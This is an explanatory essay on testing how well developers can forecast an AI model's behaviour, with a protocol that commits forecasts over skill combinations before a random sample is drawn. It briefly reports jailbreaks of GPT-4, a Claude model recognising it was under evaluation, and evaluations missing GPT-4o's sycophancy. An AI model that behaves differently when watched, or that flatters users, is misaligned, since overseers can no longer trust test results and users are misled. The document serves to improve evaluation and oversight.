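# Committing forecasts over a space of combinations before the test combinations are drawn

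## Why predict a model's behaviour instead of only testing it

A model evaluation tests an AI model for a particular capability or tendency. An evaluator writes a set of tasks, runs the model on them, grades the answers and reports a rate, such as 62 of 100 programming problems solved. Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) gives the ability to offer useful instructions on building weapons as an example of a capability, and gender bias in rating job applications as an example of a tendency. Developers use such results to decide whether a model is fit for release, but they want to know how the model will behave for its users, who will send it requests that no evaluator thought of.

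Test results are often a poor guide to how a model behaves after release. Shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, users found prompts that got round its safeguards. With the earlier GPT-3, people discovered only after release that the model did much better on many tasks if it first wrote out its reasoning step by step, so the tests before release had understated what it could do. Tests also commonly overstate what a model can do. For example, if the model met the test questions during training, a high score partly measures memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of tests before release to reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards.

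Small changes to a test can change its result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that rephrasing users' statements as questions cut models' agreement with the user by 24 percent across models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Phrasing of prompts can shift chatbots' agreement levels, UK testing finds* (2026). An evaluator who had tested only one phrasing would have reported a rate that did not hold for the other. The model's environment may matter too. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of the environment and measured how much each one changed the model's rate of unsanctioned behaviour. Such work is partly a response to criticism of red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* relays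 the criticism that red-teamers find bad behaviour because they search for it, which leaves open how common it is.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that Claude 4.6, an Anthropic model, often remarked during tests by Apollo Research that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. The agenda also reports that OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 missed the excessive sycophancy of GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users. It concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

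More tests help, but Chan notes that real conditions vary too much for anyone to test them all. Anthropic likewise says that standard evaluations cannot feasibly cover all of a model's rarest risks. A developer therefore has to infer how the model will behave in untested cases from the cases it has run, and one can test how well it does this.

### Chan's prediction evaluation

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published Chan's proposal for such a test on 9 April 2024. He calls it a "prediction evaluation". (Evan Hubinger had already briefly discussed the idea as "prediction-based evaluation" in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*.) It uses two sets of evaluations of the same model. A forecaster, who may be a person, team or program and is often the model's own developer, receives the results of the initial evaluations and predicts how the model will do on the second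 set, the test evaluations. An administrator chooses the tests and sets the rules. A judge grades the predictions once the results are in, though in Chan's main example the administrator does this too.

That example concerns a licensing regime, which is hypothetical, in which developers of certain high-risk models need a regulator's approval before release. The developer submits a model along with the evaluations it has already run. Then:

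1. The regulator builds a set of test evaluations from the ones submitted. The tasks stay in the same category, but the inputs may be more varied.
2. It puts the developer in a controlled and monitored environment, where the developer cannot run the test evaluations on the model.
3. It gives the developer a detailed description of the test evaluations.
4. For each one, it asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
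5. The developer hands in its predictions.
6. The regulator compares them with what the model in fact does.

A developer that cannot predict the second set probably cannot predict the behaviour of its model in the world either, and this is the inference on which the whole proposal leans. If the developer's answers are not much better than chance, which Chan puts at about 50 percent for yes/no questions, the regulator has a reason for caution. It might ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring after release, or block release until the developer predicts better. (Chance is 50 percent for a coin-tosser. If the model succeeds on nine tests in ten, a developer who always answers "yes" is right 90 percent of the time and has shown very little.)

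Yes/no answers also lose information, because a developer who is 95 percent sure of success and one who is 55 percent sure both answer "yes". If the forecaster states a probability instead, the administrator can grade it with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the forecaster gives the model an 80 percent chance of passing a test. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the model passes and 0.8² = 0.64 if it fails, so a forecaster who believes the 80 percent expects an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty of a pass would worsen the expected score to 0.2. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*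 (d'Eon, 2024) lists it as one of several common choices for judging predictions of behaviour and finds little agreement among researchers about which to prefer.

Honest reporting matters here because a regulator considers it worse to call a dangerous model safe than to call a safe model dangerous. Chan considers a heavier penalty for underestimating a model's capabilities, but notes that this would give developers a strong incentive to overestimate them. He suggests that the regulator could also assess the reasoning behind a forecast, or look for developers who consistently overestimate across several evaluations. Alternatively, the regulator can use a proper score, keep it neutral between the two errors, and be cautious when making its decision afterwards.

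Chan acknowledges that a developer unsure how its results generalise could run a wider range of evaluations and make no predictions. If the new results look safe, perhaps it may trust the model even though some of them were surprising. This approach has some merit, particularly where the new tests resemble the conditions of use. But a pass rate doesn't show which results were surprising. A developer that finds failures in a different place from where it expected them learns that its picture of the model is wrong, but only if it wrote down its expectation first.

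His other doubt is that accuracy might hardly vary between forecasters or between models, perhaps because nobody can predict such results at all. In that case, there would be little point in measuring it case by case. A later paper, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), used a fitted line to predict the rate of sycophantic or unsafe responses in one domain from the rate in another, for models that weren't used to fit the line. It measured accuracy with R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average of the new results. R² was above 0.5 in 72 of 90 tests, and above 0.9 in 32. But in 7 of the 50 tests of unsafe responses it was negative, which is worse than guessing the average. So predictability does vary a good deal with the model and the domain. The paper doesn't show how much it varies with the forecaster's skill, because all the forecasts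 came from one method.

### When the forecaster runs the test

A forecaster can easily score well on a prediction evaluation without understanding the model, by running the test evaluations on it and reporting the results as predictions. Chan expects the temptation to do this to be strongest when a regulator examines a developer, and weaker when a developer runs the exercise internally to learn something. In the regulator case, the forecaster also owns the model, has the hardware and holds a detailed description of the test.

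The forum proposal *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* would have developers predict a model's outputs on validation prompts that are new for each attempt. This stops a developer from reusing results from an earlier attempt, but the developer could still run the model on the new prompts before submitting its predictions.

Chan suggests two families of restrictions that research could investigate, one on what the forecaster knows and one on what it can do. His one condition is that they must not be so strict that accurate prediction becomes impossible even for a well-understood model. He does not work out how much each restriction would hinder a forecaster that is not trying to cheat, but the hindrance seems considerable.

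The administrator could limit what the forecaster knows in several ways. One is to give only a high-level description of the test evaluations, such as "questions about laboratory chemistry, some of them dangerous". Even a forecaster who knows exactly how the model treats each kind of request would then have to guess the mix of requests and their exact wording, and AISI's 24 percent figure suggests that wording matters. A bad score might therefore reflect ignorance of the test more than ignorance of the model. The administrator could instead describe some of the test evaluations in full and withhold the rest. A cheating forecaster could still run the evaluations that were described, and an honest one would have no information about the rest. The administrator could also share fewer initial results. That would leave less evidence to generalise from, but it probably would not constrain a developer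 at all unless the developer scrupulously ignored its own results from months of work on the model.

Limiting what a forecaster can do is difficult because honest study and cheating use much the same tools. A forecaster without access to the model cannot run the test, but also cannot run a small experiment to check a hunch or look inside the model. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that attention patterns within a network (roughly, which parts of the input the network draws on) can help predict what it does on inputs the researchers had not yet tried. A prediction evaluation ought to reward that sort of insight, but a forecaster needs access to the model to gain it.

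A tight deadline hinders forecasters who study the model more than those who cheat by running the test, because running a hundred short prompts takes minutes, whereas working out why a model fails on some of them can take weeks. (This may reverse for tests in which the model works for hours on a single task.) A cap on computing power has a similar defect. If the test set is small enough for the administrator to run, it is usually small enough for the forecaster to run, and a cap low enough to prevent this would also rule out some serious methods of prediction. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), for example, describes training one model to forecast the behaviour of another, including how consistent its answers would be on a second run. On held-out data, the trained forecaster beat two leading general-purpose models that had received no such training. Such training takes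 computing power, quite possibly more than the test itself.

The monitored room in the second step addresses the cheating directly, but the regulator has to be sure that nobody inside can access the model or contact a colleague who can, and the developer's team has to work away from its own tools and records. This may be tolerable for a forecast that takes an afternoon, but it is hard to imagine a serious study of a model being done this way.

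The administrator may not need to hide the questions, since there is some evidence that seeing them helps forecasters less than one might fear. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers asked language models to predict their own behaviour and, in the most generous version, showed each model the exact items on which they had measured it. On a test of sycophancy, the predictions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B correlated with its measured behaviour at only 0.20, and a forecast that never consulted the model did better. A team of engineers with logs and experiments might get much more out of the same items than a model predicting itself. Even so, reading the questions is a smaller risk than running the model on them before forecasting, which would ruin the test.

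### Hiding the sample

An alternative is to reveal all the possible questions, hide which of them will count, and take the forecasts first. The administrator publishes a list of familiar ingredients, such as skills, topics, tools or instructions, and a rule for combining them. Each combination is a cell, and the model's behaviour on it is the outcome to predict. Pairing 30 skills with 40 topics, for example, gives 1,200 cells. The forecaster sees every cell, may study the model as it likes, and submits a probability for each cell in a form that it can't alter later without detection. The administrator then draws perhaps 60 cells at random, runs the model on them and averages the Brier scores. A forecaster who had secretly run 60 cells beforehand would on average find 3 of them in the draw, and would have to run all 1,200 to be sure of covering the whole draw. The design therefore relies on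 the cost of running every cell, instead of a locked room, to keep the forecaster from learning the answers in advance, and it works only if that cost is high enough. It is also narrower than Chan's, because it tests forecasts about new combinations of known elements and leaves out wholly new kinds of task. Nobody seems to have published a run of the full procedure on an AI model, so the case for it has to come from derivation, from other fields that have used parts of it, and from experiments on how well people and programs forecast models' behaviour.

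## Defining the space of combinations

Before forecasting begins, the administrator has to list every cell. The rule for combining the ingredients determines how many cells there are. The administrator also has to decide what counts as success in a cell, which combinations make no sense, and how to tell whether a seemingly new combination is new to the model.

### Counting the cells

If the ingredients come in several kinds and each cell takes one of each kind, the space is a full grid. Its size is the product of the number of levels, or possible values, of each kind. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image generators on simple drawings in 8 colours and 4 shapes, which gives 8 × 4 = 32 cells. Adding 10 sizes would give 320 cells.

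If the ingredients are all of one kind, a cell can be any k of the N ingredients, and the number of cells is the binomial coefficient, N!/(k!(N − k)!). Suppose the administrator lists 40 skills in writing and reasoning, such as metaphor, red herring (bringing in an irrelevant point to distract from the question) and modus ponens (inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P). If each cell is a set of three skills that the model has to use together in a short passage, there are 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 cells. Taking the skills five at a time gives 658,008. The cells overlap a good deal, since each skill occurs in 741 of the 9,880 three-skill cells and each pair of skills in 38.

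This count ignores order. If order matters, each set of three becomes six cells and the space grows to 59,280. Order often matters when the ingredients are operations that the model carries out one after another. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers trained small blocks of input vectors, each of which made a language model perform one operation on a string of digits, and then put two blocks in the same prompt. In one set of tests, the model succeeded 12.5 to 13.6 percent of the time with the blocks in one order and 44.0 to 89.8 percent in the other, a difference that averaging the two orders would have hidden.

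A grammar is a set of rules that can apply to their own results, so it generates infinitely many expressions unless the administrator limits the depth of nesting. Take 4 basic commands, such as "jump" and "run", and 2 connectives, "and" and "after", each of which joins two expressions into a longer one. If S(d) is the number of expressions with at most d levels of nesting, then S(0) = 4 and S(d) = 4 + 2 × S(d − 1)². This gives 36 expressions at depth 1, then 2,596, then 13,478,436. (Many of them mean the same thing, which will turn out to matter.)

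Limiting depth also separates the effect of new combinations from the effect of greater depth. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) held out programs from training in five ways. One was to train on programs of one to four lines and test on programs of five, and another was to test on operations in an order that never occurred in training. A model might pass one of these tests and fail the other. In one experiment, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) drew training and test expressions from the same generator to test new combinations without also testing greater depth. An administrator who wants to learn about combinations should also avoid testing greater depth, by setting the limit at a depth the model is known to handle.

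### Skill-Mix

The 40-skill example is a smaller version of *SKILL-MIX*, an evaluation for which Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) collected 101 language skills and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. For each test, they drew k skills and one topic at random, asked a model for a text of at most k − 1 sentences that illustrated all the skills, and then gave it a chance to improve its answer. With k = 3 there are 166,650 × 100, or about 16.7 million, possible tests, and with k = 5 there are about 7.9 billion. They ran 100 tests for each k.

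The model under test wrote three texts for each combination of k skills. A language model graded each text three times, and a majority vote decided each point. A text could earn k + 3 points: one for each skill and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and keeping to the set length. Only the best of the three texts counted. GPT-4 earned full marks on 94 percent of the tests with two skills, 68 percent with three, 52 percent with four, 36 percent with five and 29 percent with six. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 53 percent with two skills to 8 percent with four.

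Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still do worse when they have to combine skills. In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each lost between 4 and 10 percent in accuracy when they had to use a skill inside a longer task that required several.

The figures for GPT-4 also show why the administrator should choose k to suit the model. If the model passes or fails nearly every cell, a developer who always makes the same forecast will again score well. The administrator can find a k at which results vary by running a small trial. The trial should use combinations outside the space, or the administrator should announce which cells it used.

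Yu and colleagues kept most of their ingredients secret and released only 10 skills and 10 topics, so that developers could not train for the test. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) later used two of the released skills to test a new training method. The commitment protocol can't use secret ingredients, because forecasters have to know every cell to predict it. The administrator therefore has to fix the model version before publishing the list. A list of only ten skills would also make just 45 pairs, which anyone could run.

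### Choices to make before the forecasts

Yu and colleagues chose skills with a Wikipedia entry or listing, reasoning that every current model had trained on Wikipedia. But a model can still be bad at a skill it has read about. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-Chat earned full marks on only 46 percent of tests that asked for just one of these skills at a time. Such weaknesses would make some forecasts too easy. A forecaster who knows that the model cannot do modus ponens at all can correctly predict failure in 741 of the 9,880 cells without learning anything about combinations.

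A better check is to test each ingredient alone. In its experiments on editing records, *When Skills Fail to Compose* counted a pair of skills only if the model scored at least 90 percent on each alone. This left 20 of 30 ordered pairs for each of the two smaller models and all 30 for the largest, so the space depends on the model, and the administrator has to run the check before listing the cells. The number of trials matters too. If the administrator runs 20 trials and requires 18 successes, a skill with a true success rate of 90 percent will fail about a third of the time.

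Combinations that pass the check can still be hard. Average accuracy on the pairs that passed was at most 7.6 percent when the model had to apply both skills in one step, and at least 99 percent when it applied one skill, wrote down the result and then applied the other. The administrator must therefore also specify whether the model may work in steps.

**Which combinations make no sense.** Yu and colleagues excluded troublesome combinations by removing whole skills. They dropped situational irony because it combines poorly with other skills, and pied piping, a common feature of English grammar, because a model would get credit for producing it by accident. They also dropped some skills that even a person would find hard to grade. Alternatively, the administrator can remove particular combinations. *When Skills Fail to Compose* left out pairs whose operations cancel out, such as a shift left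 followed by a shift right, and pairs in which the second step has no visible effect. In the 40-skill example, ruling out one pair of skills removes 38 cells, so ruling out five pairs with no skill in common removes 190 and leaves 9,690.

The rules for excluding unreasonable combinations must not depend on how the model performs. An administrator who calls a combination unreasonable after seeing the model fail on it is changing the outcome after the forecast. Some odd combinations will still be drawn, and the rules should specify in advance whether to count them or replace them with another draw.

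**How much each cell counts.** Equal weights are simple, but users do not ask for all combinations equally often. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that certain skills often occur together and that combinations of closely related skills tend to be redundant. If 10 of the 40 skills are close relatives, 1,470 of the 9,880 cells contain at least two of them. The administrator might give such cells less weight, or give more weight to combinations that are common in use. Either is defensible if the weights are public before the forecasts, since they determine which mistakes are expensive. The choice of ingredients works like a weight as well. When Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills, GPT-4's rate of full marks with five skills fell from 24 to 12 percent. (Both figures come from a stricter version that gave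 no credit for a skill if the text mentioned it by name.)

A model that samples its answers may pass a cell on one run and fail it on the next. The administrator can record a cell's outcome as a pass or fail from a single run, or as a success rate over many runs. Sethi and colleagues usually generated 20 images per condition and, for object size, counted a model as succeeding at a given size if at least half of its images passed. This threshold converts the rate back into a pass or fail, so 45 percent is a fail and 55 percent is a pass. With 20 runs, a measured rate near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the true rates behind those two results may be the same.

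The forecaster has to know such details. If the model passes a cell 40 percent of the time on a single run, the best of three independent runs passes 1 − 0.6³ = 78 percent of the time. The grader makes an even larger difference. With three skills, GPT-4 gave LLaMA-2-70B-Chat full marks on 2 percent of 100 tests, while LLaMA-2-70B-Chat gave itself full marks on 47 percent of 30 tests. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and judged GPT-4 the more accurate grader, though five human graders also disagreed a good deal with one another. Because a forecast depends on both the model and the grader, the administrator should fix the grader, its prompt and the rubric along with everything else.

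### When a combination counts as held out

In research on generalisation, a held-out combination is one that was absent from the model's training although all its parts were present. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) states this as two conditions: training and test share no combination, and every ingredient and rule of combination in the test also occurs in training. For example, "jump twice and turn left" is a fair test for a model that has learned "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left".

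The protocol also requires that the forecaster has not run the combination, which is separate from whether the model trained on it. If a developer had never run a combination on which the model trained heavily, its forecast would still be a real forecast, but a correct one would be weaker evidence of how the model generalises.

Researchers choose how to split training from test combinations, and their choice affects the score. According to *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026), they usually pick a split that keeps the test combinations out of training as far as possible. In the protocol, the test cells are drawn at random, so nobody picks them, but the administrator still doesn't know which ones appeared in the model's training data, because developers of large models seldom publish it.

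Yu and colleagues avoided this problem with a probability argument. Let p be the average share of short texts that show a given skill, q the average share that are on a given topic, and L the number of sentences in the training data. If skills and topics occur independently, on average at most pᵏ × q × L texts in the data show a given set of k skills on a given topic. Call this bound B, and suppose it is well below 1. Even if every such text covered a different combination and the model had memorised them all, memory could account for at most a share B of all combinations. If the model succeeds on a share larger than 1.5 × B, more than a third of its successes must be on new combinations.

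The estimates of p and q come from GPT-4's labels on random samples of RedPajama, an open collection of training text. With the 17 most common skills left out, the bounds are p ≤ 0.0144, q ≤ 0.0022 and L ≤ 50 billion. For five skills, these bounds make B about 0.07, and GPT-4's success rate of 12 percent just exceeds the required 10.5 percent. For six skills, B is about 0.001 and GPT-4's success rate is 8 percent.

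The result for five skills is fragile because it assumes training data the size of RedPajama, which has 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Zhao and colleagues put B at 11 percent for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, but training on that many would raise the required rate to 16.5 percent. GPT-4 may have trained on more. The result for six skills would hold even with training data fifty times the size of RedPajama, although it depends more on the assumption of independence, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs of skills. The argument fails for three skills, because the same formula allows an average of 328 texts per combination. The 9,880 cells of the running example, which do not specify a topic, may well include many that a model has seen. An administrator who wants cells that are probably new should combine five or six skills or choose rarer ones.

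Researchers can be surer of what a model has seen if they do some of the training themselves. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write texts for random sets of one, two or three of the Skill-Mix skills, kept the 13,957 that earned full marks, and used them to fine-tune two smaller models. The texts with two or three skills drew only on 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48, from fields such as logic and theory of mind, appeared only singly, so the fine-tuning covered each of them but never combined them. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of these 48 skills. With three skills, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's score rose from 4 to 37 percent and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 8 to 49. With four, more than any fine-tuning text contained, both rose from 1 percent, LLaMA to 9 and Mistral to 26. With five, they reached only 2 and 13 percent.

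Getting better at the single skills explains little of this improvement for LLaMA. A version trained only on the single-skill texts went from 46 to 87 percent on single skills but only from 4 to 5 percent on sets of three. The models seem to have learned something about combining skills in general. GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, so Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the grading with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and found a similar improvement. But the 48 skills were held out only from this extra training. Nobody outside the companies knows which combinations were in the models' earlier training data, and LLaMA was already better at pairs of the held-out skills than at pairs of the others before the extra training.

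### Combinations that are new only in name

Even a complete record of the training data would not be enough to determine whether a combination is new, because two different combinations can be the same task. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call this composition equivalence. Two sequences of operations are equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set.

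The operations on strings of letters include "filter", which keeps only the vowels; "mode", which returns the most frequent letter; and "sort", which puts the letters in alphabetical order. These three operations have six possible orders.

| Order of operations | Result for "banana" | Result for "pepper" |
|---|---|---|
| filter, mode, sort | a | e |
| filter, sort, mode | a | e |
| sort, filter, mode | a | e |
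| mode, filter, sort | a | nothing |
| mode, sort, filter | a | nothing |
| sort, mode, filter | a | nothing |

The six orders of "filter", which keeps only vowels, "mode" and "sort" contain only two distinct tasks. All six return "a" for "banana", because its most frequent letter is a vowel. For "pepper", the result depends on whether "filter" or "mode" comes first. If "filter" does, the result is "e", the most frequent vowel. If "mode" does, it returns "p", which "filter" then deletes. The position of "sort" makes no difference. A model trained on "filter, mode, sort" and "mode, filter, sort" has therefore in effect trained on all six orders. The other four would meet the usual definition of held out, but a test on them would not include a new task.

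Pruthi and colleagues trained small language models on sequences of six such operations, showing them only the input and the final output, and tested them on unseen sequences. Accuracy was near zero when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and it rose with the share that did, reaching roughly 80 percent when all of them did. When the operations were six random letter substitutions, whose combinations almost never coincide, accuracy on unseen combinations was exactly zero. Models that learned to write out each intermediate result got nearly all unseen combinations right when the length was one seen in training.

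The finding carries over, at least in part, to a larger model and real programs. Llama 3 8B was trained to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that contains several implementations of the same function. Its accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other implementations of the functions in the test, and only a little when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. Equivalence may not be the only cause, since real programs differ in other ways that the experiment could not control for.

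Partial equivalence is enough to distort a test. Pruthi and colleagues treated two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on as little as 1 percent of 1,000 random inputs. When they raised the threshold to 95 percent, many partly equivalent sequences ended up on both sides of the split, and accuracy on the supposedly new sequences rose from a few percent to over 80 percent.

They also found that accuracy depends on module coverage, which is how well the positions and neighbours of each operation in training match those in the test. An operation may appear in training without ever coming first or following a particular other operation. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch in positions grew, even for the models that wrote out their intermediate results. Sethi and colleagues' image generators likewise did better after training on many combinations with few examples of each than on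 few combinations with many examples of each. For sets of skills without an order, one would check which other skills each skill was combined with in training.

However, a model may behave differently on equivalent tasks. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, two models learned to combine skills with particular partner skills, at median accuracies of 98.0 and 95.3 percent. Replacing the partners with separately trained versions that performed the same operations and scored at least 90 percent alone reduced accuracy to 12.7 and 0.5 percent. These skills were blocks of learned vectors, and ordinary instructions may well be more interchangeable. Still, equivalence gives an administrator a reason to suspect that two cells are duplicates, and a few runs on cells outside the space can show whether the model treats equivalent cells alike.

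Because writing skills have no exact outputs to compare, an administrator could adapt the test by grading sample passages against the rubrics of other cells. Suppose the list contains both "metaphor" and "figurative comparison", and passages that earn the point for one almost always earn it for the other. Merging them leaves 39 skills and 9,139 cells. Of the 741 cells that disappear, 703 were near copies of cells that remain and 38 required both skills. Without the merger, a forecaster who had run one cell would have a good idea of the result in its near copy, so the space would take less work to cover than its 9,880 cells suggest.

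## Committing the forecasts and drawing the sample

Once the administrator has settled the space, the forecaster and the administrator make a series of moves, and most ways of cheating consist of making one of them too early or too late. The order is as follows:

1. The developer fixes the model version. If it can still train the model after seeing the cells, it can teach the model those combinations, or make the model fail at all of them, which is just as easy to forecast.
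2. The administrator publishes the space, the scoring rule, the number of cells it will draw and the source of the seed, the random number that determines the draw. Forecasters who don't know the scoring rule don't know what to report. If it were the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of the Brier score, someone who believed that a pass was 80 percent likely would do best to report 1.
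3. The administrator also fixes the prompts, the grader and the exclusion rules. If these stay open until the results are in, it can use them to shift the score.
4. The forecaster commits its forecast table. Without a commitment it could change its forecasts for the drawn cells after the draw.
5. A source that neither side controls produces the seed. If the forecaster can learn the seed before step 4, it only has to run the drawn cells, and the size of the space protects nothing.
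6. A published program turns the seed into a list of cells. An administrator who picked cells by hand could favour or punish the forecaster.
7. The administrator runs the model on the drawn cells and grades the answers. A forecaster who did this could report whatever fitted its forecasts.
8. The forecaster opens its forecasts for those cells. If it did so before the grading, the grader would know which verdicts helped the forecaster.
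9. The administrator computes the score and publishes what others need to recompute it. Otherwise they have to take the number on trust.

### Ballots and dice

Colorado follows much the same order when it audits elections. Scanning machines record how they read each ballot, and in a "comparison audit" officials draw some of the paper ballots at random and check them against those records. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) sets the dates. At least 32 days before election day, the state publishes the risk limit, the largest chance it will accept that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. By 5 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, each county uploads a list of its ballots and the file of machine readings, with a digital fingerprint of each file. On the thirteenth day, randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at an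 open meeting until they have a seed of at least 20 digits. A number generator turns the seed into a list of ballots to check, which the state publishes before midnight.

The state still does this. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) reports that 20 dice supplied the 20 digits at the meeting for the 2025 election. Orange County also uses dice, and its page *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* points observers to a tool for reproducing the sample.

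In this comparison, the machine readings correspond to the forecast table and the paper ballots to the outcomes. A county that could upload its file after the dice meeting could pass the audit by correcting only the records of the drawn ballots. The paper ballots are kept in sealed containers from the time of scanning, so their contents are already fixed when the sample is drawn. A model's outcome on a cell doesn't exist until somebody runs the model, and a changed model may give a different outcome. Step 1 therefore has to prevent such changes, as the seals do for the ballots.

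Colorado also draws more ballots if the first sample does not satisfy the risk limit, and counts every ballot by hand if necessary. This is fair because the rule for continuing was public beforehand. An administrator could likewise enlarge its sample of cells, but only under a rule published in step 2.

### Hiding the forecasts and binding the forecaster

The simplest way to commit to the forecasts is to publish the whole table before the draw, on a site whose timestamps the forecaster does not control. This binds the forecaster, but rival forecasters could copy the forecasts. A table that shows where a developer expects its safeguards to fail would also help people who want to get around them.

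A hash commitment avoids this. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a 256-bit number, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, or to recover a text from its hash except by guessing. Suppose the forecaster gives cell 4,812 an 80 percent chance of a pass. It writes down the cell's number, the forecast and a salt, which is a long random string, and hands over only the hash of all three. To open the commitment later, it reveals the forecast and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash. It can't switch to 30 percent, because it would need to find a salt that gave the same hash with the new forecast. The salt also keeps the forecast hidden until then. If forecasts are whole percentages, without a salt anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

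A forecaster who is willing to reveal the whole table afterwards can commit to it with one salted hash. Revealing only the drawn cells requires a separate salted hash for each cell. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a system of this kind called NoCherry, built for people who keep a benchmark private and want to prove that the questions they disclose are a random sample and not the best ones. The benchmark's keeper registers a list of salted hashes, one for each question, and a later public random value determines which questions to reveal. The list takes about 67 bytes per item, so it would take a manageable 660 kilobytes or so for the 9,880 three-skill cells of the running example, but about 530 gigabytes for the 7.9 billion five-skill tests of Skill-Mix.

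A Merkle tree reduces the commitment to a single hash. With four cells, the forecaster makes the four salted hashes, hashes the first two together and the last two together, then hashes the two results together and hands over only this last hash, called the root. To open cell 3, it reveals that cell's forecast and salt, along with a proof made up of the hash of cell 4 and the joint hash of cells 1 and 2. The administrator recomputes the hash of cell 3, hashes it together with that of cell 4, hashes the joint hash of cells 1 and 2 together with the result, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Doubling the number of cells adds one hash to the proof. A proof for one of 9,880 cells needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, and a proof for one of 7.9 billion needs 33. Karamuk and colleagues leave a Merkle version of NoCherry to future work, but the technique is decades old. The forecaster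 still has to compute a forecast for every cell, unless the rules let it commit a program instead.

Each cell's place in the tree must match its place in the published list. Otherwise the forecaster could commit two forecasts for the same cell, one high and one low, and open whichever turned out better.

Because the undrawn forecasts stay hidden and fixed, the administrator can later draw from the same table again with a new seed. The forecaster may have run every cell in the space by then, but it can't use the results to change its forecasts.

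### Where the seed can come from

Dice are easy to understand, but rolling them requires a meeting and witnesses. A lottery result would also work if the rules name the lottery and the date in advance. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, suggest lottery results as a source of randomness for auditors of AI models. They also show that one public sample can be used to check several claims if everything to be evaluated was fixed before the sample was drawn. Similarly, several forecasters can share one draw if all of them have committed first.

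NoCherry uses a randomness beacon called drand, a network of computers that jointly publishes a fresh random value every three seconds. Nobody can predict the next value unless enough of the computers collude. The keeper sends its commitment to several independently run servers, which record when it arrived and sign a receipt. A few seconds later, the beacon publishes the value that determines the sample, and a server must refuse any commitment that arrives too close to that moment. If at least one of the servers whose receipts an auditor requires is honest, the keeper can't pass off a late commitment as an early one. A forecasting test can allow more time, so its administrator could specify a beacon value from the following day.

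Two parties who distrust each other can also make a seed without outside help. The administrator picks a secret random number and publishes its salted hash. The forecaster then submits its commitment and a random number of its own. The administrator reveals its number, and the hash of the two numbers together is the seed. The forecaster can't steer the result because it picks its number without knowing the administrator's, and the administrator can't because it had to fix its number first. However, the administrator learns the draw first and could claim to have lost its number if it disliked the result, so the rules should count a lost number as the administrator's failure and not as a reason for another draw. Outsiders also have to trust that the two aren't working together, since a forecaster who knew the administrator's number in advance could steer the draw.

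**A seed that is public too early.** *TypedCSIP* (Liu and Tan, 2026) tests a method for classifying conflicts between Chinese laws. Because results vary with the random start of each training run, Liu and Tan trained with 18 different seeds. They generated the seeds by feeding a number generator the first eight digits of the hash of an earlier registration of theirs, 8607bca5. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so a researcher using this method can't choose seeds after seeing the results.

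It would not keep the draw secret. The earlier registration dates from 14 May 2026 and the new one from 15 May, so the two researchers could have known all 18 seeds before they locked their plan. They were guarding against a different problem, and they report that they registered the plan before taking any measurements. But a forecaster who knew the seeds in advance could work out which cells would be drawn, run them and enter the results as forecasts.

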